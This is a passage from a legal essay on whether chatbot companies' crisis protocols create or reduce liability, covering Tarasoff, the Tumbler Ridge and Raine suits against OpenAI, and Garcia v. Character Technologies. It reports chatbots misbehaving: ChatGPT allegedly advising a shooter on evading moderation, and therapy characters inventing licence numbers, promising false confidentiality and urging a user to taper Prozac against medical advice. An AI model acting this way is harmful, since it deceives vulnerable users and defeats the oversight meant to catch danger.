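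The doctors' duty to Tarasoff came from their relationship with Poddar and from what they knew or should have known about him, even though she had not relied on them and they had promised her nothing. If a court likened a chatbot company to a therapist, the company could not avoid a similar duty by having no crisis protocol.

The companion app's lawyer might answer that the protocol would itself invite the comparison, because an app that screens for suicide and sends people to clinicians looks more like a therapist than an app that just chats. OpenAI's lawyers do not seem to share this worry. In a motion described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient threatens an identifiable person. In its defence, it also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts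 more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

OpenAI did much the same in the Raines' case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. These are a defendant's arguments, and a plaintiff can reply that a chatbot that recommends help 100 times and keeps talking has not done much, but a company without any clinical escalation would have no such referrals to cite in its defense.

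A court that did find a special relationship would more likely base it on the companion app's conversations with users than on the helpline number. The app remembers what users tell it, talks to them for hours and calls itself their friend, and it would still do so if the company removed the protocol.

### What the universities knew

Universities are a closer comparison than psychotherapists because treatment isn't their main business but they often have protocols for students in danger. Two state supreme courts considered universities' duties in 2018.

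*Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* concerned a graduate student who killed himself in 2009. The Massachusetts court held that a university has a duty to take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has stated plans or intentions to die by suicide, or has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before. MIT did not owe Nguyen that duty because his earlier attempts had come well before he enrolled and he had not told MIT's staff of any plan.

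The court then described the reasonable steps. A university with a suicide prevention protocol should start it. One without a protocol should arrange clinical care and, if the student refuses, alert the student's emergency contact. So the university's knowledge creates the duty, and the protocol is a way of performing it. The companion app's lawyer reverses this by treating the safeguard as the source of the duty. On the Massachusetts court's reasoning, an institution that decided against a protocol would owe the same duty and would have to improvise when a student said he wanted to die.

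In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court*, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed his classmate Katherine Rosen in a chemistry laboratory. University staff knew that he had been hearing voices and that he believed other students were insulting him. Rosen argued, among other things, that the university took on a duty to protect her when it set up systems for responding to threats. The California Supreme Court instead based the duty on her relationship with the university, and held that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during classes and related activities. It did not decide whether the university had breached that duty.

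The California court noted that many colleges had adopted threat-assessment protocols after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech. Those protocols made it harder for any college to argue that such violence was unforeseeable or that nobody could do anything about it. If most companion apps had crisis protocols, a plaintiff could make a similar argument against an app that had none.

The university also warned that a duty would discourage colleges from offering mental health services and encourage them to expel troubled students, but the court was not persuaded. This warning resembles the admission argument because both rest on the prediction that institutions will do less for people if helping them brings liability.

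Neither decision applies easily to an app, because a university admits its students individually, teaches them and often houses them, while the company behind an app may have only a user's email address. *Nguyen* also gives the lawyer some support. The duty depends on actual knowledge, and the court did not expect non-clinical staff to probe for suicidal intentions a student had not expressed. A company might conclude that it is safest to know as little as possible about its users.

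### The account that OpenAI suspended

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Employees discussed whether to tell the police, so OpenAI could not say that it knew nothing about her. The company suspended the account but told nobody, and she opened another. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at a school and killed herself.

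OpenAI told CBS News that it had considered a referral to law enforcement and concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing OpenAI in other cases, quotes the threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also said that sending the police to users' homes too readily could distress young people. This concern is fair, and it would apply to many more users than the few who go on to hurt someone.

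The plaintiffs, by contrast, allege that several members of OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the Canadian police and that the company refused in order to protect its reputation. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter badly wounded, first sued in Canada in March and then, Futurism reports, replaced that suit with one in the United States. By September, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims. British Columbia has also sued, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province's complaint likewise alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

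A voluntary undertaking would be an awkward basis for these claims. OpenAI had a procedure for referring dangerous users to the police, and a plaintiff could call that a protective service. But if the duty extends only as far as the undertaking, OpenAI would say it undertook to report imminent and credible risks and decided in good faith that this was not one. The people at the school had presumably never heard of the procedure, so they could not have relied on it. They would therefore have to prove that carelessness in the review increased the danger, and *Paz* suggests that leaving the danger unchanged is not enough.

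The plaintiffs' better arguments rest on what OpenAI knew and what ChatGPT did. They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) recounts a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making 3D-printed guns. If the report is right, the plaintiffs can base a claim on what ChatGPT told the shooter, and that claim could succeed even if no safeguard creates a duty.

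In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, partly because they raise questions of that province's law. If a Canadian court decides them, neither the Restatement nor *Tarasoff* will bind it. OpenAI also asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. IT之家 reports that the company filed this motion several weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December.

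OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology would count as a party admission, but it is not a concession that the law required a report, because people can regret not doing something they had no duty to do.

A Florida case illustrates how monitoring can deprive a defendant of a defense. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument so simply about Tumbler Ridge, where its system raised an alert and its staff read the conversations. The companion app's lawyer could fairly cite the two cases together, since a company that had never monitored conversations could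 have made the Florida argument in both.

### Flags that nobody may have read

The Raines' allegations fall between those two cases. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on their behalf, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message a probability score for categories such as self-harm and violence. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, and the photograph he sent on the day he died scored 0%.

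The complaint contrasts this with ChatGPT's handling of copyright. ChatGPT would refuse requests for a book's full text, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make software act on what it detected. The Raines allege that the company could also have sent messages to human reviewers, and that it chose not to use these abilities in conversations about suicide.

The seven claims listed on the first page of the complaint do not include negligent undertaking, even though these figures came from the detector and seem to illustrate the lawyer's fear. The claims include strict liability and negligence for a defective design and for failing to warn. The Raines use the flags mainly to argue that OpenAI detected the danger and did nothing, which does not require them to prove that the company had volunteered to watch over their son.

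OpenAI could answer that a score in a database isn't knowledge in the ordinary sense. In Tumbler Ridge, employees read the conversations and argued about them, but the allegations about Adam's flags describe what software recorded. A court applying a test of actual knowledge like the one in *Nguyen* might want proof that a person had seen the flags. It would be strange if that requirement rewarded a company for never assigning anyone to read its most serious warnings. Lior discusses a similar allegation in *Gavalas v. Google*, where a father says that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it.

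None of the 2026 rulings reported in the OpenAI cases settles whether the company owed anyone a duty. In April, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between suicide and harm to others. That is a hint that what a defendant knew will matter, but he was deciding whether two lawsuits could proceed at once. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley's order of 3 December concerned only whether the public could read the shooter's conversations.

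Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a San Francisco judge's order keeping a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger. OpenAI had already suspended the account before she sued, and the judge acted within about a day. An emergency order like this protects someone while a case continues and doesn't decide whether the company owed her anything.

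### When not looking is the mistake

Lior would like courts to fill the gap with a narrow duty to protect or warn. It would apply when a company's automated systems have flagged a conversation as potentially dangerous. The company might then have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. She thinks the duty could cover self-harm as well as violence, and that adults could perhaps name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. A court could apply the duty under ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether software is a product.

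She acknowledges that trained psychotherapists are not good at predicting violence, and that there's little reason to expect content moderators to be better. Violent language is so common online that many warnings would be false alarms. *Tarasoff* involved one named woman, while a chatbot user may talk about violence without naming anybody. A broad duty could also push companies into monitoring millions of private conversations and passing what they find to governments.

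If a flag triggers the duty, as Lior proposes, a company can avoid the duty by not flagging anything. This is the same weakness that the lawyer wants to exploit. Lior acknowledges that an overbroad duty might lead companies to "avoid monitoring entirely", but she argues that courts would probably reject wilful blindness now that there is clear evidence of serious harm.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats, supports her. Two tugs sailed into a gale off the coast of New Jersey and lost the barges they were towing. Neither had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The owner could not use ignorance of the weather as a defence when an inexpensive radio would have provided the forecasts.

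The companion app's lawyer could reasonably reply that the tug owner already had a duty to take care of the barges, and the court was deciding only whether sailing without a radio was careless. A chatbot company disputes that it has a duty to look after its users at all. If it is right, it has no more obligation to check for suicidal messages than a passer-by has to patrol the beach. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist "should" have recognised, but only because the therapist already had a duty to the people at risk.

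That reply works better for a telephone company than for a chatbot maker. A telephone company carries other people's words, whereas a companion app writes half of the conversation, and its maker chose how it would respond to lonely users. A plaintiff can argue that the maker must use reasonable care in designing those responses, and that a careful designer would find out whether suicidal users were receiving them. De Freitas and Cohen have published figures on how often users of such apps mention their mental health, so the company would also struggle to claim that it had no reason to check.

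Even without a detector, a company whose app stores conversations to remember its users already has the message about wanting to die on its servers. After the user's death, the family's attorney could obtain the message, read it to the jury, and ask why the app could recall the name of the user's dog but did nothing about the message.

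## What leaving the safeguard out can cost

The family's attorney would ask that question to persuade the jury that the app was defectively designed. The third premise of the admission argument is the companion app's lawyer's assumption that leaving out the crisis protocol is cheaper. But a plaintiff can present the missing safeguard as the defect, and at least one has.

In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba over the shooting at Florida State University. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that one of her core allegations is that ChatGPT has no adequate way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human for assessment. Joshi has to prove, among other things, that a reasonably safe chatbot would have had such a feature, but she does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a clinic.

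### Two tests for a defective design

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to rely on either.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The California court later limited the test to cases in which jurors can rely on everyday experience, such as when a car's brakes fail at a red light. A chatbot company would argue that jurors have no everyday experience to tell them how a language model should answer a suicidal user. The family would reply that the company sold the app as a friend, and that jurors know what a decent friend does on hearing that someone wants to die. The lawyer is right that friends do not run suicide screening, but few would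 continue the conversation without responding to what they had heard.

The other test weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse in other ways. In California, once the family proves that the design caused the death, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In many other states, the plaintiff has to prove that the risks outweighed the benefits and identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the company could practicably have sold.

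Leaving out a crisis protocol has few benefits. It saves the company some engineering time and lets a novelist write a scene about suicide without seeing a helpline number. For the company's lawyer, the main benefit is a lower chance of FDA regulation, but the company could hardly tell a jury that it left users unprotected for that reason.

Causation is probably the company's best defence under both tests. Suicide usually has several causes, and a user who saw a helpline number might have ignored it. The family would have to persuade the jury that the protocol would probably have made a difference, which is harder if the proposed protocol is only a link at the foot of the screen.

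### Where a plaintiff finds the safer design

If a competing app already has a crisis protocol, the family can use it to prove that the technology exists, that a company can afford it, and that users tolerate it. Evidence rules may keep a company's own later fixes from the jury, but they generally don't cover changes made by somebody else.

The comparison has to be fair. A small company could reasonably say that it cannot employ trained reviewers around the clock as OpenAI does. But it would struggle to explain why its product could not acknowledge what the user wrote and suggest professional help, as Rosebud's journalling app does. As more companies add protocols, by choice or because a state requires them, the lawyer's advice becomes riskier to follow.

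A plaintiff may also find the alternative in the company's own software. The Raines make this argument when they compare ChatGPT's handling of suicide with its refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. Suppose the companion app already blocks explicit sexual messages to keep its place in the app stores. Its filter reads each message, estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category, and if so changes the reply. A suicide detector would do much the same for a different category, so the company could not easily argue that such a detector was impossible to build or too intrusive.

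Suicide risk is harder to detect, though, because a suicidal user may never mention suicide, while a request for the text of a novel is usually obvious. Refusing a suicidal user can also do more harm than refusing someone a chapter of a book, because a person who has just confided in the app may take the refusal as rejection. OpenAI or the companion app's maker could therefore accept that it had the technology but argue that a flat refusal would have been a worse design.

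That argument works only against a flat refusal. The family could propose a narrower rule under which the app never discusses methods of suicide, gives the helpline number, and otherwise continues the conversation. That rule would avoid most of the harm the company says a refusal would cause.

### Failure to warn

A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. This claim is separate from the design claim, and a plaintiff can bring both. Rinkerman notes that the maker of a children's product may have to give parents enough information to judge the risk and step in.

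A disclaimer such as "not a therapist" may not be an adequate warning, because a parent would not learn from it that the app may go on talking to a suicidal teenager for hours, or that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. Even a good warning does not usually excuse a company that could have removed the danger at reasonable cost.

A warning can still help the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway explained that a plaintiff cannot blame an injury on the contents of a product's warning if they never read it or already knew the risk. A company that gave no warning cannot argue that the plaintiff failed to read it, and to argue that the plaintiff already knew the risk, it must prove that they learned of it elsewhere.

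Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers. The defense objected that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or restricting his use of technology. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead those habits, and she let the claim proceed.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

Conway signed the ruling on 20 May 2025, at the early stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

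To decide whether the app was a product, she started from the principle that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products. An earlier court had used that principle to reject a claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person alleged that its design distracted a driver, because that claim did not concern any ideas the app expressed.

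Garcia objected to the app's content, citing sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected to its design, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

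Conway's examples of design complaints did not include a missing crisis protocol. But a missing protocol closely resembles a missing reporting tool, because a plaintiff can object to the lack of the feature without blaming anything a character said. The company could answer that a protocol exists to change what the character says, so a claim about its absence is a claim about expression. That answer is weaker if the protocol is a helpline banner outside the conversation than if it is a rule about how a character must reply.

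Conway's negligence ruling is worse for the companion app's lawyer, who fears that a protocol would create a duty of care. Garcia argued that Character Technologies, the company behind Character A.I., owed her son a duty because it controlled the app and aimed it at minors. Conway found no authority for a special relationship on those grounds, but she held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and could control that risk. On that reasoning, the duty begins at launch, and leaving out the protocol does not avoid it.

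Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component part, based on allegations that Google contributed technology to the model and helped integrate it into the app. Many small apps run on another company's model. If other courts follow her, those models' suppliers will have their own reason to insist on a crisis protocol.

### The speech question

A First Amendment defense could still greatly reduce what a company pays for an omission. The defendants argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because the chatbot's output was speech, which users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

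The defendants compared their characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which receive constitutional protection. Conway thought the comparison depended on whether a language model's words express something, and that the defendants had not explained how they do. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt that a company makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to a language model.

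The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this "only a cursory analysis". Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might offer plaintiffs "false hope". The defendants asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025, according to Rinkerman. No appeals court ruled on the question before the case ended.

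If a higher court decides that a chatbot's output is protected speech, claims about what chatbots tell people will become much harder to win, but claims about missing features might survive. A company would then face less liability for a bad reply, but perhaps almost as much as it does now for having no crisis protocol.

### Settlement and bankruptcy at Character.AI

Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the agreement Character.AI and Google reached in January 2026 covered several suits, including Garcia's, over injuries to underage users, two of whom had died by suicide. According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring it again. Three other families' suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. One plaintiff's filing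 described a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", but the terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

Three days before Garcia's dismissal, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to the company's high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive also mentioned "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

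In December, the winning bidder offered a little over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). In August 2024, the company had announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google. Google also hired the founders and other key staff, so the difference between the platform's price and the Google deal does not measure what the lawsuits cost.

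The bankruptcy is weak evidence of how much omitting a safeguard costs a company, because the service was expensive to run and the settlement terms, including how much of the money came from Google, remain private. But the company listed litigation and regulation among the causes, and the companion app's lawyer should not ignore that.

Character.AI later added several of the safeguards that the lawyer fears without giving up the label that the lawyer wants to protect. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations, and in 2026 it announced measures to direct users to support when they mention self-harm. It still called itself an "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy papers, although no court ruled on whether that label was accurate.

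### The Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer

Besides their claims over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, the Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law. They are also suing on behalf of their son Adam for harm he suffered before he died. Among other remedies, they want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about suicide methods and end conversations about self-harm, which are safer designs they say OpenAI should have used from the start.

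OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It cited the chatbot's referrals to help and said in its answer to the complaint that he had considered suicide long before he used ChatGPT. It also accused him of misusing the product, whose terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its protective measures.

Like the referrals, the accusation of misuse is a defence only for a company that built safeguards, because it depends on the user having evaded them. A jury might dislike OpenAI blaming a 16-year-old for getting around safeguards that the company has said can degrade in long conversations. But the argument would then be about whether the protocol was good enough, and OpenAI would at least have evidence to support its case.

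The number of suits also means that a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot treat such a claim as a remote possibility. *Carrier v. OpenAI*, which Tech Justice Law brought against the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, is one of many. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more on 14 October.

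### State suits over claims of safety

On the same day in October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. In June, Florida had become the first state to sue the company, over similar concerns.

Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge in the October suits as deception. The states allege that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, and giving dangerous medical advice. A state suing under a consumer protection law generally does not have to prove a design defect the way a bereaved family does.

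The potential cost is large. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that states won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

The companion app's lawyer could use these suits to argue against adding safeguards. OpenAI added many, and the states now accuse it of creating a façade of safety, partly because some of its guardrails are easy to bypass. A company that never advertised a crisis protocol could not have exaggerated how well one worked.

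However, the states are attacking what OpenAI told people about safety, and a company can make safety claims without having any safeguards. The states count the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app among the false assurances. A companion app with a similar rating has also made a safety claim to parents, and that claim is harder to defend if the app ignores a child who writes about wanting to die. The lawyer would do better to check that the advertising matches the protocol than to remove the protocol.

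Moen reviewed federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general, and reports that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Companies have settled, but lawyers have no verdict from which to estimate what a jury would award.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The lawyer's third premise can still be tested with arithmetic. Without a protocol, a company's expected annual liability is the number of claims it expects multiplied by the average cost of each, including legal fees. With a protocol, the company expects fewer claims but pays to run the protocol. It also accepts some added chance that a regulator will reclassify the app as a medical device. Leaving the protocol out is cheaper only if:

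claims avoided × cost per claim < cost of the protocol + added chance of reclassification × cost of reclassification

Every figure in this table is invented to show how the comparison works, and none is an estimate for a real company.

| Invented annual figures | Small wellness app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims without a protocol | 0.02 | 40 |
| Expected claims with a protocol | 0.01 | 20 |
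| Cost per claim | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of running the protocol | $30,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of reclassification | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Added chance of reclassification | 2% | 2% |
| **Total without a protocol** | **$100,000** | **$200 million** |
| **Total with a protocol** | **$120,000** | **$140 million** |

With these numbers, the lawyer's advice to leave the protocol out would save the small app $20,000 a year but cost the maker of the general-purpose chatbot $60 million a year.

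The small app's company saves money by adding the protocol only if doing so raises the chance of reclassification by less than one percentage point. The protocol avoids $50,000 in expected claims and costs $30,000 to run, a net saving of $20,000. Reclassification would cost $2 million, so an added 1% chance of it cancels that saving.

The lawyer therefore has to estimate the very small amount that the safeguard itself adds to the risk of reclassification. An app that promises to reduce anxiety might have a 10% chance of reclassification because of its advertising. If a crisis protocol raises that to 10.5%, only the added 0.5 percentage points belong in the comparison, and the protocol is worth adding. A lawyer could easily use the full 10.5% by mistake, which would attribute to the protocol the 10% risk that the advertising had already created.

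For the general-purpose chatbot, the added chance would have to exceed 8% to change the result. It is probably much lower, because people use the chatbot for so many other things that a crisis protocol is little evidence of its overall purpose. The number of claims the protocol prevents matters most to the chatbot's maker. If it prevented only three a year instead of 20, it would save $15 million and cost $20 million to run, so it would not pay for itself even with no regulatory risk. The company should therefore focus on finding out whether the protocol works.

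The small company also has a cheaper option than a detector. Suppose a fixed helpline link costs $1,000 a year, doesn't raise the chance of reclassification, and reduces expected claims only from 0.02 to 0.018. The total cost is then $91,000, compared with $120,000 for the detector and $100,000 for doing nothing. On these figures, even if the lawyer is right about the detector, adding the link costs less than leaving out every safeguard.

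The lawyer's case is stronger if the company has very little money. Suppose it has $500,000 in assets and no insurance. A $5 million claim would bankrupt it, but it could lose only that $500,000. Its expected loss without a protocol falls to $10,000 a year, less than the detector costs to run, so leaving the detector out is cheaper for the company even with no chance of reclassification. The bereaved family would bear most of the loss. The founders could not be sure of escaping liability, however. In *Garcia*, Conway refused to dismiss Character.AI's founders at the outset and gave the plaintiff time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them.

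A jury deciding whether the company was negligent would use the company's figures differently. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. His calculation includes every death, even those the company leaves out because nobody sues. If one preventable death in five leads to a claim, a protocol that avoids 0.01 claims a year prevents 0.05 deaths. At $5 million per death, that is an expected loss of $250,000 a year. The burden on the small app is $30,000, or $70,000 if the jury includes the regulatory risk.

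The small app's maker could therefore save $20,000 a year by leaving the detector out and still be negligent by a wide margin. It could also owe more than the amount assumed in the table, because courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation to punish a defendant. Rinkerman lists failing to warn of a known danger and failing to do adequate safety studies among the grounds on which courts have awarded them.

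## What a "not a therapist" notice does

A disclaimer is the cheapest safeguard the companion app's company could add, because it takes one sentence and needs no detector or reviewers. It is also the hardest to see as an admission, because a "not a therapist" notice denies the status the lawyer is afraid of conceding.

A "not a therapist" notice probably does show that the company expected some users to treat its app as a therapist. The lawyer would argue that people deny only what somebody might otherwise believe. But this is a concession about the users, and it leaves open what the app is.

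The effects of a notice don't all help the same side. It may inform users of something they didn't know. It may also limit how far they can reasonably rely on the chatbot, which matters if they later sue. It may help define what the product is for, or prove that the maker foresaw the use it disclaims. All of these effects matter when a user opens a chat with a character labelled "psychologist" that claims to hold a licence, and the same screen has a banner with an instruction to treat everything as fiction.

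### Five therapy characters and two notices

Such characters are easy to find. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of them on Character.AI for two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. They searched the site for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist", then chose the four most used general therapists and the most popular psychiatrist. Users had created all five, and each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions.

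One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, posing as an adult with anxiety and depression whose psychiatrist had recently switched their antidepressant from Lexapro to Prozac. The invented patient was unhappy with both Prozac and the psychiatrist.

Two of the five characters eventually helped the user come off Prozac. One therapist character began sensibly, asking about side effects and whether the user had talked to a doctor. Fifteen messages later it praised the user's bravery. Near the hundredth message it suggested cutting a 20 mg dose to 16 mg, waiting about a week and cutting it again. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought Prozac was working, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character resisted for about 150 messages before it offered to work out a timeline.

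All five characters also promised that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms let the company use and commercialise what people write. The promise looks worse now that the company is in bankruptcy. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general asked the judge to address privacy before letting the company sell its data.

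The researcher kept steering the conversation towards stopping the medication, so the tests don't measure how often real patients get this advice. Therapist and psychiatrist characters open with a notice that the user is not talking to a "real person or licensed professional", but it disappears once the user starts writing. A second notice stays below the text box in every chat on the site and tells users to treat what the character says as fiction. Yet one of the five profiles described its character as "a licensed therapist", and another offered to diagnose the user.

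### What the notices achieve

Both notices are accurate and probably suit a user who came for role-play, but they work less well for a user who wants help. The clearer notice is gone by the time the character makes a claim, and that claim is more recent, more specific and addressed to the user personally.

404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes how persuasively a chatbot can claim to be a therapist. The reporter spent weeks talking to therapy bots on AI Studio, a Meta service that lets people make their own chatbots, and most of them invented licence numbers and degrees when pressed. One called itself a licensed psychologist with more than ten years' experience, gave the number LP94372, and offered to guide the reporter through checking it. Checking would presumably have shown that the number was false, but the offer makes the claim sound more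 credible to anyone who doesn't check.

Chatbots from companies other than Character.AI and Meta have behaved similarly. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a news organisation tested popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, a character playing a doctor gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when the reporter asked for one. None of these tests measured whether users believe the notice or the character, and Hengesbach and Winters say it is an open question whether the notices are enough.

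Suppose a user stops taking Prozac on a character's advice, is harmed and sues. The company would argue that nobody can reasonably rely on a product that carries a notice to treat its words as fiction. This is a respectable defence to a misrepresentation claim, because the plaintiff usually has to prove that relying on the statement was justified. The defence is weaker if the character claimed its licence was real, because the product then contradicted its own warning. Consumer protection claims generally depend on the overall impression a seller creates, and a disclaimer in small print does not make up for a prominent false claim.

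A notice does little to define what a product is for. Device regulators weigh it against everything else the maker says and builds, and there's no obvious reason for a licensing board to trust it more. Character.AI can also point to its rule against characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters found such characters using the site's own search box, and an unenforced rule is poor evidence of what a company intends.

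The lawyer has a better point about foresight. The opening notice appears on therapist and psychiatrist characters, so Character.AI evidently has some way of recognising them. A plaintiff could ask why the company still left the words "a licensed therapist" in a therapist character's profile. The notice does help prove that the company knew about these characters, but removing it would do very little to weaken that proof, because the site also counts interactions and had recorded 4.8 million with the psychiatrist character.

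### Practising by title and by function

Licensing laws commonly forbid unlicensed people both to claim a profession's status and to do its work. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or using a title such as "physician" to suggest that they are authorised to.

A disclaimer is relevant to a case about the use of a professional title, which depends partly on what the public would understand. It is almost useless in a case about function, because it doesn't change what the product does.

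A software company can't solve the problem by applying for a licence either. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, quotes official guidance from California that bars corporations and other "artificial legal entities" from practising medicine and reserves licences for humans. The company therefore has to keep its product from doing a licensed professional's work or claiming the title.

A California rule about titles, in effect since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying, in their advertising or functioning, that a licensed human is providing their advice or care. A banner reading "This is A.I." is directly relevant because it indicates that there is no human at all. But the rule also covers how the product functions, so a character that claims a licence in the chat could break it.

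Under a functional test, whether telling a user to see a psychiatrist is a clinical act depends on whether the app has already done a clinician's work. Teachers and sports coaches often tell people to see a doctor, and nobody expects them to hold a medical licence. An app that names the user's illness before recommending a psychiatrist would be in a weaker position, because of the naming rather than the recommendation.

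### Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's suit over the character Emilie is mostly about the use of a professional title. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from many results. Her profile described the user as her patient. By mid-April, users had interacted with her about 45,500 times.

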